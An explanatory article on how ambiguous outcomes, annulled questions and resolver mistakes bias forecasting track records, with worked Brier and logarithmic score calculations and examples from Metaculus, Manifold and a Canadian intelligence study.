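# How Ambiguous Outcomes and Grader Discretion Bias Forecasting Track Records

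## How a forecast becomes a score

A forecasting track record summarises how closely someone's stated probabilities matched what later happened. Forecasting platforms, weather services and AI developers keep such records, and people use them to decide whose probabilities to trust. The score is calculated from the probability given for each question and the recorded outcome. Somebody has to decide what outcome to record, and sometimes what happened does not fit the question as written. The record keeper must then drop the question, pick a side or reinterpret the wording. Any of these choices can change a forecaster's measured accuracy even when the forecasts stay the same.

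The *resolution criteria* are the written rules for what counts as Yes, No or a given value. The *resolution* is the official decision on how the question turned out, and the *resolver* is the person, panel, token vote or AI model that makes it.

### One question from wording to score

Most questions are easy to score. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested AI systems that research a question and return a probability. One of their questions was whether the first estimate of UK GDP growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The criteria specify the Office for National Statistics (ONS) release of 13 August as the source. Wang and colleagues set the forecast date at 1 July, after the quarter had ended but before its figure was public, and gave the systems only material published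 before that date. Suppose a forecaster says 30%.

On a live platform the question would also have a closing time, after which nobody can change a forecast. Metaculus, an online platform that scores thousands of forecasters, asks that questions close at least an hour before the resolution date. It averages each forecaster's score over the whole time the question was open, so an early forecast counts for as long as it stands. The time at which forecasts are scored can change the result considerably. According to an exchange under *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, the platform's community forecast had a Brier score (an error measure, defined below, where lower is better) of 0.126 over all times and about 0.092 at resolution.

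The ONS put growth at 0.4%, as Investment Week reported that morning in *'Resilient' UK economy registers 0.4% growth in GDP in Q2 2026* (2026). The resolver compares 0.4% with 0.6% and records No. On 30 September, the ONS's *GDP quarterly national accounts, UK* (2026) raised the figure to 0.5% and left the first quarter at 0.6%. The revision does not affect the resolution because the criteria specify the first estimate, and 0.5% would also have meant No.

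Platforms aim for criteria this tight. Metaculus describes its criteria as "akin to a legal contract" that forecasters agree to by taking part. Only its administrators can resolve a question, and they can re-resolve it if they later find that they resolved it incorrectly.

### Two scoring rules

The commonest measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, averaged over questions:

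$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

$p_i$ is the probability of Yes on question $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the question resolved Yes and 0 if it resolved No. Lower scores are better. The GDP forecaster scores (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question. Some benchmarks convert the Brier score (BS) to a *Brier Index*, 100 × (1 − √BS), which puts the constant 50% forecaster at 50 and a perfect one at 100.

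The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that existing schemes could reward forecasters more for hedging than for stating what they thought would happen, and he wanted a score that removed this temptation. His version added the squared differences between forecast and outcome for both rain and no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2. The 0.19 he calculated for ten rain forecasts would be 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale commonly used today.

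Why the temptation goes away takes one line of algebra. Say that a forecaster believes the chance of Yes is $q$ but reports $p$. The score to expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and the forecaster can only control the first term on the right, which is zero when $p = q$. Honesty is the best policy on average. Statisticians call a rule with this property *strictly proper*; Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the whole family. Some natural-looking rules lack it. Suppose the score were simply the probability given to what happened, higher being better, and the question were whether a fair die will show a six. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* has the sum: the honest answer of 17% earns 0.72 on average, and a dishonest 5% earns 0.80.

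The *logarithmic score* is also strictly proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is never above 0 for a yes-or-no question, and higher is better. (Waghmare and Ziegel add a minus sign, which turns it into a penalty.) The GDP forecaster gave No a 70% chance and scores ln 0.7 = −0.36.

The two rules diverge for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If an event fails to happen, a 99% forecast gets a logarithmic score of −4.6 and a 99.9% forecast gets −6.9, while their Brier scores barely differ, at 0.980 and 0.998. Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores because of this sensitivity below 10% and above 90%, but it limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which prevents infinite losses. Good Judgment Open, another public platform, uses the Brier score. The difference matters for records with doubtful outcomes, because one wrong entry can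 move a Brier average over $N$ questions by at most $1/N$, but can move a logarithmic average by any amount unless the platform sets a limit.

### Calibration

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency with which the events happen. If a forecaster says 80% on ten questions, of which seven resolve Yes, and 20% on ten others, of which two do, the 80% forecasts are off by 0.10 and the 20% forecasts match exactly. Weighting each group's error by its share of the questions gives the *expected calibration error*, 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. In practice, evaluators sort forecasts into bins, usually ten, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of its questions that resolved Yes.

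A forecaster can be accurate but poorly calibrated. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored within one point of each other on the Brier Index, but had calibration errors of 0.110 and 0.058, respectively. Calibration also doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. In Brier's example, it rained on three days out of ten, so a forecaster who said 30% every day would have been perfectly calibrated without helping the public decide which days to carry an umbrella.

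### Scores against the truth and scores against other people

By the algebra above, even a forecaster who knows the exact chance $q$ expects a Brier score of $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 on a coin toss and 0.0475 on an event with a 5% chance. An absolute score therefore depends heavily on which questions it covers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 rare events. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than chance on the coin tosses, and averages about 0.125. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but lowers its coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.1. The second looks clearly better, largely because coin tosses leave more room to improve.

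Relative scoring is one way around this. Metaculus uses both kinds. Its *Baseline score* compares a forecast with a flat 50%, and its *Peer score* is the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question, times 100. If three people had given the GDP question 10%, 30% and 50%, their scores after the No would have been:

| Forecast of Yes | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Peer score |
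|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.11 | +42 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.36 | +4 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | −46 |

Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so a hard question does not lower everyone's score. Other methods adjust the Brier score for difficulty. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the Brier score of the median of the 11 preceding forecasts by other people. ForecastBench, a running comparison of AI and human forecasters, subtracts an estimate $\gamma_i$ of each question's difficulty and adds back the average difficulty, which gives $BS_i - \gamma_i + \bar\gamma$ (*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, 2026).

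Relative scoring also gives some protection against unclear outcomes, but only where forecasters agree. If they all said 90%, every Peer score is zero whichever way the resolver rules. If one said 90% and another 20%, the ruling determines which of them looks like the better forecaster.

### Where unclear outcomes come from

Sometimes a question's wording does not cover what happened. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a 2016 bet that by the end of 2021 a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear whether "regularly" referred to the run-up to the deadline or to any earlier period, and whether a company's test kitchen, where the food was at first free, counted as a restaurant that sold food. The two sides brought in an arbiter, who remained unsure of the ruling after making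 it. A question can also rest on a false assumption. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would add, before 2026, a feature explaining its news feed recommendations, but the question writer did not know that Facebook had already done so.

In other cases the wording is good enough but the facts are missing. In March 2022, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv that year at 92%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022). The evidence never supported a firm Yes or No. Metaculus' *Will Russian troops enter Kyiv, Ukraine before December 31, 2022?* had 760 forecasters and resolved as Ambiguous, which on that platform means that nobody gets a score.

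The source that the criteria rely on can also disappear, decline to comment or revise its figures. The ONS revision is a mild example. If the GDP question had been whether growth would exceed 0.4%, without specifying the first estimate, the answer would have been No on 13 August and Yes on 30 September, partly because the ONS changed its methods in between. Gil describes a more serious case from Tradesports, a prediction market. Traders bet on whether a North Korean test missile would leave the country's airspace by a certain date, and the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. The launch took place, but the department declined to comment and the market paid out on No. That was correct under the criteria, but traders who had forecast the launch lost their bets. When a source no longer exists, Metaculus tries to replace it with a functional equivalent unless the question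 rules this out, but administrators must still judge what counts as equivalent.

### One unclear question in ten

How much can a single case matter? Take a forecaster with ten questions. Nine are clear, and the mean Brier score on them is 0.08, so their squared errors add up to 0.72. The tenth, which the forecaster put at 90% Yes, turns out to be unclear. The record keeper has four options:

| Treatment of the tenth question | Its own score | Mean over the record |
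|---|---|---|
| Drop it | none | 0.72 / 9 = 0.080 |
| Rule Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | 0.73 / 10 = 0.073 |
| Rule No | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | 1.53 / 10 = 0.153 |
| Record one half | (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16 | 0.88 / 10 = 0.088 |

The forecasts are the same in every row, but resolving the question No gives a mean score more than twice as high as resolving it Yes. Dropping the question gives a mean very close to the Yes result rather than a neutral midpoint, so it spares the forecaster a large loss if the truth was No and takes away only a small gain if the truth was Yes.

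Recording an ambiguous outcome as one half gives a perfect score of 0 to a forecaster who said 50%, even though nobody could settle the question. It also produces different scores from averaging the two possible scores, which would give the 90% forecaster 0.41 on the question and 0.113 across the whole record.

Ten questions is a tiny record. In a record of $N$ questions, the gap between a Yes and a No on this one forecast is 0.8/$N$, or about 0.003 over the 287 questions that Wang and colleagues used. But the differences that people draw conclusions from are also small. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds gave difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.086 for superforecasters (people whom earlier tournaments had identified as highly accurate) and 0.103 for the best AI systems at the time. One disputed ruling on a 90% forecast would produce the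 same gap of 0.017 in a record of 47 questions.

Bias can enter the example's Brier score at two separate points in the formula. One is the set of questions included in the sum. Wang and colleagues began with 292 questions written by AI systems, discarded 31 and left 7 unresolved. They took questions from the prediction market Polymarket only where the market had resolved to 0 or 1. They also scored each model only on the questions it had answered, and two models had declined some political ones. These omissions don't necessarily distort a score. A forecaster whose 90% is honest and accurate expects 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 on the tenth question, close to the 0.08 on the rest, so losing such questions at random would hardly matter. Omissions bias the score when the forecaster would have done unusually well or badly on the missing questions.

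The other route is the recorded outcome $y_i$. In this case the question stays in the record, but its outcome is wrong or open to argument. An *outcome error* is a recorded outcome that differs from the one supported by the criteria and the facts. Finding these errors requires checking each question against its criteria and the evidence. That check will not reveal a selection problem, because every outcome in a record can be right even when its good score comes from the removal of other questions.

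## What dropping unclear questions does to a record

Metaculus removes unclear questions from its records under two labels. It uses *Ambiguous* when nobody can establish what happened, as with the question about Russian troops in Kyiv. Reports may conflict, the available material may not cover the event, or an expected data source may have disappeared. Metaculus uses *Annulled* when the facts are plain but the question gives no clear way to turn them into an answer. This can happen because the criteria didn't cover the outcome, or because an assumption turned out to be wrong, such as that an agency would keep calculating a statistic the same way. Before Metaculus introduced the Annulled label in April 2023, it marked both kinds of question Ambiguous.

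Metaculus scores neither kind, arguing that doing so would be unfair. If two people read the criteria carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, ruling for one gives the other a bad score through no fault of their own. The platform's combined forecast is also less informative, because it mixes answers to two different questions.

Dropping a question is supposed to be a last resort. Administrators apply the written text if they can reasonably interpret it, and sometimes clarify a question while it is still open, usually early, when forecasters can adjust with little effect on their scores. Complaints about wording that are first raised after a question closes must meet a higher standard of evidence. For the questions it expects to have the most impact, Metaculus can name a person or panel in the criteria, called a Resolution Council, whose ruling decides the resolution.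 Under the rules Metaculus published in June 2025, the company decides every resolution in prize competitions at its sole discretion.

### How often it happens

The best available figure for Metaculus is a historical rate of about 8%, which Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* as a benchmark for questions written by AI systems. The rate presumably covers both labels, since only one existed until 2023. Metaculus calls such resolutions "rare instances" in its *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament*. One question in twelve is not rare, though a tournament with short deadlines and careful editing may well have a lower rate than the site as a whole.

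Bosse and colleagues estimated that about 3.9% of their own questions needed annulling. The estimate is based on three cases among 100 questions that an expert forecaster resolved by hand. Its 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the sample is too small to show that their questions are clearer than those on Metaculus. Their automatic resolver annulled only 0.3%, because the model that did most of the resolving, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, tended to avoid annulment. All three hand-annulled questions failed because the data source was unavailable. Two relied on sources that didn't publish the required figures, and the third failed because a US government shutdown had halted data collection. A shutdown can remove many questions at once, all about the same country in the same months.

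### The arithmetic of exclusion

Suppose the record keeper drops a share $d$ of a forecaster's questions. Let $S_{kept}$ be the average score on the questions that remain and $S_{dropped}$ the average that the others would have received if someone had settled their outcomes. The score on the full record is the weighted average of the two:

$$S_{full} = (1-d)\,S_{kept} + d\,S_{dropped}$$

Subtracting this from the kept score gives the bias:

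$$S_{kept} - S_{full} = d\,(S_{kept} - S_{dropped})$$

If 8% of questions are dropped, and the Brier score is 0.12 on the kept questions and 0.30 on the dropped ones, the score on all questions is 0.92 × 0.12 + 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.134. The published score is better than the full score by 0.014, which is nearly as large as the 0.017 gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems in the comparison by Kučinskas and colleagues. The table keeps the published score at 0.12 and varies the share of questions dropped and the score on them.

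| Share dropped | Full score if dropped questions average 0.12 | ... 0.30 | ... 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.120 | 0.127 | 0.135 |
| 8% | 0.120 | 0.134 | 0.150 |
| 20% | 0.120 | 0.156 | 0.196 |

If a question is Ambiguous in Metaculus' sense, $S_{dropped}$ has a real but unknown value. For example, Russian troops either entered Kyiv, as the question defined it, or they did not. If a question is Annulled, there may be no fact to discover until somebody chooses how to interpret it, so the full score depends on that choice.

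The bias is zero if the two scores are equal, as they are on average when questions are dropped at random. The statistician Donald Rubin gave the classic account of when analysts can ignore missing data. In a forecasting record, his condition is that the reason a question was dropped is unrelated to the score it would have received.

Whether a question is dropped is often connected to how hard it was to forecast. Unclear outcomes are more likely over long horizons, as Gil points out, because the world has more time to change in ways the question writer did not foresee. Distant events are usually also harder to forecast, so the dropped questions would tend to have worse scores than the kept ones. The opposite can happen too. If a question is dropped because its source stopped publishing an uneventful monthly figure, forecasters probably lose an easy success from their records.

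The more serious problem arises when the outcome influences whether anyone asks for a question to be dropped. A forecaster who says 90% on a hundred questions, ninety of which come true, has a mean Brier score of 0.090 and perfect calibration. If the forecaster then finds faults in the wording of five of the ten misses and persuades the record keeper to remove them, while nobody examines the wording of the hits, the mean falls to 0.052. The remaining 90% forecasts came true about 95% of the time, so the forecaster seems more accurate but too cautious. Even if all five complaints were justified, examining only the misses biases the record.

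In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a post on the prediction market site Manifold, the user dreev describes how someone could do this deliberately. Someone creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on Yes. If aliens arrive, the creator collects. If they don't, the creator starts a debate about whether "aliens" had to mean extraterrestrials, concludes that it is fairest to void the market (N/A on Manifold, which reverses all trades), and gets the stake back. The post's rule of thumb is that voiding may be the least unfair option if the ambiguity was no more likely to arise under one outcome than under another. This is a good test for a track record but not quite sufficient, because questions can be unclear for reasons unrelated to the answer and still be unusually difficult.

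It also matters whether questions are dropped before or after their outcomes are known. Bosse and colleagues generated 14,073 questions and kept 1,499 after removing duplicates and questions that AI checkers thought vague, trivial or hard to resolve. They cut far more than 8%, but they did so before anyone knew the outcomes, so the cut could not favour forecasts that had turned out well. It did mean that their results measure accuracy only on questions that are easy to settle, rather than accuracy about the future in general. *FOReCAst* (2025), an AI benchmark built from Metaculus questions, instead selects from questions that have already resolved. It leaves out ambiguous and subjectively resolved questions, those with fewer than 100 forecasts, and those whose outcomes depend on "arbitrary or uncontrollable factors". That last criterion is harder to apply fairly once the outcome is known,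 because a surprising outcome can seem arbitrary.

### Rankings

Dropping questions can change which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose one forecaster specialises in economic releases and loses 2% of questions to annulment, while another specialises in long-range geopolitics and loses 20%. Their published scores are 0.120 and 0.115, and both would have averaged 0.30 on the annulled questions. The geopolitical forecaster leads on the published record, but with the annulled questions included, the economic forecaster leads with 0.124 against 0.152. The gap between the full scores also reflects the difficulty of geopolitics, which is a reason to compare forecasters on the same questions.

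Some platforms fill in missing forecasts to make scoring fairer when participation is unequal. The platform in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* gives participants the median score of the active forecasters for each day before their first forecast on a question, so they gain no advantage by waiting for the question to become easier. This method relies on other people's scores on the question, so it cannot help when the question has no outcome.

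Dropping unclear questions can change the ranking even of forecasters who answered the same questions. Suppose A's average Brier score is 0.01 better than B's on the 92 questions kept out of 100, and that A said 90% and B said 80% on each of the eight dropped questions. On each dropped question, A would have scored 0.03 better than B if it had resolved Yes, and B would have scored 0.17 better than A if it had resolved No. If at least six of the eight should have resolved No, B would have ranked ahead of A on all 100 questions.

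### Annulment changes what people forecast

The discussion so far has treated forecasts as fixed, with the record keeper removing some of them. But forecasters know in advance that a question may be dropped, and this changes the best forecast to give.

Take a question with a 30% chance of resolving Yes, a 50% chance of resolving No and a 20% chance of annulment. Someone who reports $p$ gets $(1-p)^2$ after a Yes, $p^2$ after a No and nothing after an annulment. With $y$ and $n$ for the chances of Yes and No, the expected penalty is

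$$y(1-p)^2 + n\,p^2$$

which is smallest at

$$p = \frac{y}{y+n} = \frac{0.3}{0.3+0.5} = 0.375$$

The logarithmic score and every other strictly proper scoring rule lead to the same answer. The forecaster should ignore the cases in which the question is dropped and report the chance of Yes in the rest. Saying 30% would score slightly worse on average, 0.192 against 0.188.

So the 37.5% is an honest forecast, but of a different quantity. A reader cannot tell from it how likely the event is, which could be anywhere from 30%, if the event occurs in none of the annulled cases, to 50%, if it occurs in all of them.

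Manifold had a market on whether a horse called Forte would win the 2023 Kentucky Derby, and the horse was withdrawn on the morning of the race. In comments on *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, one user argued that the market should have been voided, as is common in race betting, because people understood the question to be about a horse that ran. Another thought the answer was clearly No. If a horse has an 80% chance of running and wins a quarter of the time when it runs, the market should be at 25% if a withdrawal voids it and 20% if a withdrawal counts as No. Either rule works as long as everyone knows which one applies before they bet.

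The gap can be much larger. The same discussion describes a Manifold market on the 2024 US presidential election where nobody could add Kamala Harris after she became the Democratic candidate. The moderators decided to void the market only if she won. Someone who gave Harris 48%, Donald Trump 50% and everybody else 2% should then have priced Trump at 50/52, or 96%.

In the extreme case, a question can only resolve Yes or be annulled. Then $n$ is zero and the best forecast is 100%, even if Yes has a 1% chance, because a forecaster who says 100% gets a perfect score if the question resolves Yes and loses nothing otherwise. The alien market works this way for its creator, who has arranged for No never to count. It can also happen by accident, when the criteria provide a way to confirm that an event occurred but no way to confirm that it didn't. Metaculus lists such questions among those it annuls,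 because a question that can't resolve No is biased and gives forecasters bad incentives if it stands. Annulment removes the incentive only if forecasters expect it even when the event occurs.

Metaculus also annuls some questions on purpose. Its *conditional pairs* ask for two probabilities of an event, one if another event happens and one if it doesn't. Once the condition resolves, Metaculus annuls the branch that didn't occur and scores the other normally. Forecasters are supposed to disregard the annulled cases here, so the algebra gives the conditional probability that the question asks for.

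That depends on the forecasts having no effect on whether the question is annulled. The Manifold post gives the example of someone who sets up a market on whether they would be happy with a virtual reality headset, and who will void it if a low market price leads them not to buy one. A trader who believes the chance is 10% has little reason to push the price down that far. If the low price prevents the purchase, the bet pays nothing, and if the price recovers and the buyer loves the headset, the trader loses. The price therefore stays too high. Settling the market at its final price when there is no purchase would pay sceptics, but it would also reward anyone rich enough to hold the price at 1%.

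### A fifth of Canada's intelligence forecasts

The best-documented case of dropping unclear forecasts from a professional track record comes from Canadian government intelligence. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied reports written between March 2005 and December 2011 by the 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa Division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises senior officials on foreign developments. For internal use, the analysts gave their predictions numerical probabilities on a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10. For example, they gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. They gave a 9 in 10 chance that distrust between a country and an armed or political group would keep their relationship of convenience from becoming a stronger alliance.

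The second example (about the alliance) is much harder to score than the first, since people can disagree about what makes an alliance stronger. Mandel and Barnes extracted 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and 1,943 of those had numbers. Two subject matter experts from outside the division found a clear outcome for 1,562 of these forecasts and an unclear one for the other 381, or 19.6%. In the unclear cases, the forecast was usually too imprecise and the evidence conflicted. Mandel and Barnes removed these 381 forecasts, along with 30 made by teams and 18 with incomplete data, which left 1,514 for their main analysis.

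Each expert coded a separate set of forecasts, so one person's judgment decided most of the outcomes, including whether a forecast was clear enough to count. As a check, both experts also coded the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90% of them. With so few cases, the rate of agreement across the whole collection could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

The analysts did very well on the forecasts that remained. Their mean Brier score was 0.074, while always forecasting the overall frequency of events would have scored 0.240. Of their forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%. The analysts were underconfident, as the outcomes they favoured happened about 8 percentage points more often on average than their probabilities implied.

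Mandel and Barnes knew that the exclusions might have made these figures look too good. The experts had sorted the unclear cases into partial non-occurrences, unknowns and partial occurrences, so Mandel and Barnes gave these outcomes the values 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and recalculated. The Brier score rose to 0.090. In another check, they included the roughly 16% of forecasts that had no numbers, treating words such as "could" and "might" as 50%, and the score was 0.097. They considered both scores very good and concluded they could be "confident that the results are not due to case selection biases."

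This conclusion is too strong, because the middle values limit the error on an unclear case, however wrong the forecast was. In the earlier ten-question record, a 90% forecast scored 0.81 on a No but only 0.16 on an outcome recorded as one half. Even if the outcome were recorded as 0.25, the least favourable code, the forecast would score 0.42.

In the published figures, adding the 381 unclear forecasts to the 1,514 clear ones raises the average score from 0.074 to 0.090, so the unclear ones must have averaged about 0.15 under the middle codes, twice the score of the clear ones. If the unclear forecasts had all been 0.1 or 0.9 with ordinary Yes-or-No outcomes, the analysts would have had to be wrong on about 18% of them to produce that average. On the clear forecasts, they were on the wrong side of 50% only 6% of the time. So the check allows for worse performance on the unclear forecasts,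 but only by a fixed amount, and nothing in the data shows that this amount is right.

The table shows what happens under other assumptions, all of them treating the unclear forecasts as 0.1s and 0.9s except where stated.

| Treatment of the 381 unclear forecasts | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| All right | 0.061 |
| Left out, as in the main analysis | 0.074 |
| Outcomes coded 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 (actual forecasts) | 0.090 |
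| 40% wrong | 0.125 |
| Half wrong | 0.142 |
| All wrong | 0.222 |

The last row is not credible, because it requires analysts who were nearly always right about clear events to be always wrong about unclear ones. Even so, its score of 0.222 is slightly better than the 0.25 that comes from saying 50% every time, so the exclusions alone cannot account for the analysts' advantage over guessing. That margin would vanish only if many of the unclear forecasts had been at the even more extreme values of 0 and 1. It is still uncertain how good the analysts were, and scores of 0.074 and 0.14 would justify quite different levels of trust.

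The meaning of the middle codes is also unclear. If 0.75 means that three quarters of the predicted development took place, comparing the forecast with 0.75 is reasonable. If it means a 75% chance that the event happened, the expected Brier score is higher by 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. For an unknown outcome coded 0.5, the increase is 0.25. Reading all the codes as probabilities would raise the 0.090 score to between 0.128 and 0.140. The label "partial occurrence" fits a development that went part of the way, but "unknown" sounds more like an event whose outcome nobody could determine.

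The finding of underconfidence is more sensitive to dropped questions than the Brier score is. In the earlier example, removing half of the misses made a perfectly calibrated forecaster seem too cautious. The same could have happened here. If the unclear 90% forecasts came true only about 60% of the time, the collection as a whole would no longer look underconfident. Mandel and Barnes showed that pushing the forecasts towards 0 and 1 greatly improved calibration on the clear cases, but their adjustment turns 90% into 100%, which would be a mistake if the analysts had been right to hesitate. They warned other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the adjustment, but any such study would have the same problem with unclear outcomes.

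### Bounds from missing data

The rows for all right and all wrong are an example of a general method. The economist Charles Manski developed it for data with missing outcomes: calculate the result under the most and least favourable values that the missing outcomes could take, and report that range before adding any assumptions to narrow it. For a forecasting record, this needs only the probabilities given on the dropped questions. A dropped forecast $p_j$ would have scored either $p_j^2$ or $(1-p_j)^2$, so

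$$S_{full} \ge (1-d)\,S_{kept} + d \times \text{average of } \min\!\big(p_j^2,\,(1-p_j)^2\big)$$

and the upper limit replaces the minimum with the maximum. The distance between the limits is the share dropped times the average of $|1-2p_j|$, a measure of how far the dropped forecasts were from 50%.

In the example with 8% dropped and 0.12 on the kept questions, the full score is between 0.118 and 0.150 if every dropped forecast was 70%. If they were all 95%, the range is 0.111 to 0.183. If the forecasts are unknown, their Brier scores could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the range is 0.110 to 0.190. Record keepers who withdraw a question should therefore leave the forecasts on it visible. The data set that Mandel and Barnes published contains only the 1,514 forecasts in the main analysis, so an outsider has to assume values, such as 0.1 and 0.9, for the rest.

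These limits do not depend on anyone's opinion about the missing outcomes, but they are often too wide to be useful on their own. A range of 0.061 to 0.222 includes both superb and mediocre forecasters. Rubin's *multiple imputation* is an alternative. An analyst fills in each missing outcome several times with values drawn from a statistical model, scores every completed record and reports the spread. The resulting range is narrower but only as good as the model. For unclear forecasting questions, the doubtful part of the model would be the chance that the forecaster was wrong, so it makes sense to vary this chance openly, as in the table, and see how high it must be before the conclusion changes.

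The limits are tighter for comparisons between two forecasters, because a dropped question must have the same outcome for both. A record can therefore support a ranking even when it gives little information about absolute accuracy. The width of the range for the difference between the two scores is the share of questions dropped times twice the average gap between the forecasters' probabilities. In the earlier example, where A said 90% and B said 80% on the 8% of questions that were dropped, the range is 0.064 wide for A's score and 0.048 for B's, but only 0.016 for the difference between them.

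The number of dropped questions also affects comparisons across studies. In *Judging political judgment*, a commentary on the Canadian findings, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) reported that the best teams in a large forecasting tournament had achieved similar Brier scores over similar time frames. The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funded the tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015, and their own Good Judgment Project won it. They doubted that such comparisons meant much, because the questions differed in difficulty. More than half of the Canadian forecasts in the main analysis had a score of 0 or 0.01, and experts rated the forecasts as easier or harder only afterwards, when hindsight could affect their ratings. If imprecise forecasts tended to concern complicated situations, removing a fifth of the collection for unclear outcomes would have left an easier set.

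A fair comparison would also require knowing how many questions the tournament excluded. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* counts 498 closed questions in the Good Judgment Project's data, which would leave out any the organisers withdrew. If they withdrew questions at Metaculus' rate of 8%, the 498 would be what remained of about 541. A forecaster who had said 10% or 90% on the missing 43 would then have a range of uncertainty 0.064 wide, compared with 0.161 for the Canadian analysts. According to *Compromising improves forecasting*, the project's complete list of questions is public on Harvard Dataverse, which is the place to look for the true number.

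## What wrong outcomes do to a score

A track record that includes every question can still mislead if some of its outcomes are wrong. Suppose a resolver makes mistakes at random, recording the opposite of what happened on a share $e$ of questions. A share of 5% is realistic. Bosse and colleagues estimated an error rate of 4.9% for their AI resolver, although in two of the four mistakes behind that figure, the resolver failed to annul a question rather than reversing its outcome.

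### Random mistakes

A mistake swaps a forecast's two possible squared errors, $(1-p)^2$ for a Yes and $p^2$ for a No. If the event happened, the swap changes the error by $p^2-(1-p)^2 = 2p-1$. If it didn't, the change is $1-2p$. When the forecast is calibrated, the first case has probability $p$ and the second $1-p$, so a mistake adds on average

$$p(2p-1) + (1-p)(1-2p) = (2p-1)^2$$

and the expected Brier score is

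$$p(1-p) + e\,(2p-1)^2$$

For the logarithmic score, a mistake replaces $\ln p$ with $\ln(1-p)$ or the reverse. By the same steps, the expected score becomes

$$p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p) - e\,(2p-1)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The table compares error-free outcomes with a record in which 5% of outcomes are reversed.

| Calibrated forecast | Brier, no errors | Brier, 5% reversed | Logarithmic, no errors | Logarithmic, 5% reversed |
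|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.240 | 0.242 | −0.673 | −0.677 |
| 80% | 0.160 | 0.178 | −0.500 | −0.542 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 0.088 | −0.199 | −0.331 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.058 | −0.056 | −0.281 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.051 | −0.008 | −0.353 |

Random grading mistakes barely change the Brier score of 60% forecasts, because 60% is almost as far from one outcome as from the other, but they nearly double the Brier score of 95% forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, they make 99.9% forecasts score worse than 95% forecasts, even though the forecaster knew much more about the 99.9% questions.

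Mistakes also distort calibration. If the true answer is Yes on a share $q$ of questions, and the resolver reverses each outcome with probability $e$, it will record Yes on an expected share $e + (1-2e)q$ of them. With 5% of outcomes reversed, events that happen 95% of the time appear in the record 90.5% of the time, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster looks overconfident.

Wrongly recorded outcomes can reverse a ranking. Suppose two people forecast the same events, which have a true chance of 95%, and one says 95% while the other says 90%. With correct records, their expected Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.050, where lower is better. If errors reduce the recorded frequency of Yes to 90.5%, the scores become 0.088 and 0.086, so the less accurate forecaster ranks first. The higher of two forecasts gets the better expected Brier score only if the recorded frequency of Yes is above the midpoint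 between them, here 92.5%. Forecasters who expect recording errors therefore have a reason to move their probabilities towards 50%.

### Mistakes in one direction

Real mistakes often lean one way. If a question asks whether something will happen by a certain date, a resolver who finds no report of it will usually record No. That is right when nothing happened and wrong when the event went unreported, or when the resolver searched in the wrong language. Let $a$ be the share of true Yes outcomes that the resolver records as No, and $b$ the share of true No outcomes recorded as Yes. The recorded rate of events is

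$$r = (1-a)\,q + b\,(1-q)$$

About 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve Yes, and Bosse and colleagues found a similar share in their own set of questions. If the true rate were 30%, and a resolver missed a fifth of the events but never wrongly resolved a question Yes, 24% of questions would resolve Yes.

The effect on a calibrated forecast is $a\,p\,(2p-1)$, which is negative for any forecast below 50%. Missed events therefore improve the scores of people who give low probabilities. With a fifth of events missed:

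| Calibrated forecast | Brier, no errors | Brier, 20% of events missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.074 |
| 30% | 0.210 | 0.186 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.266 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.234 |

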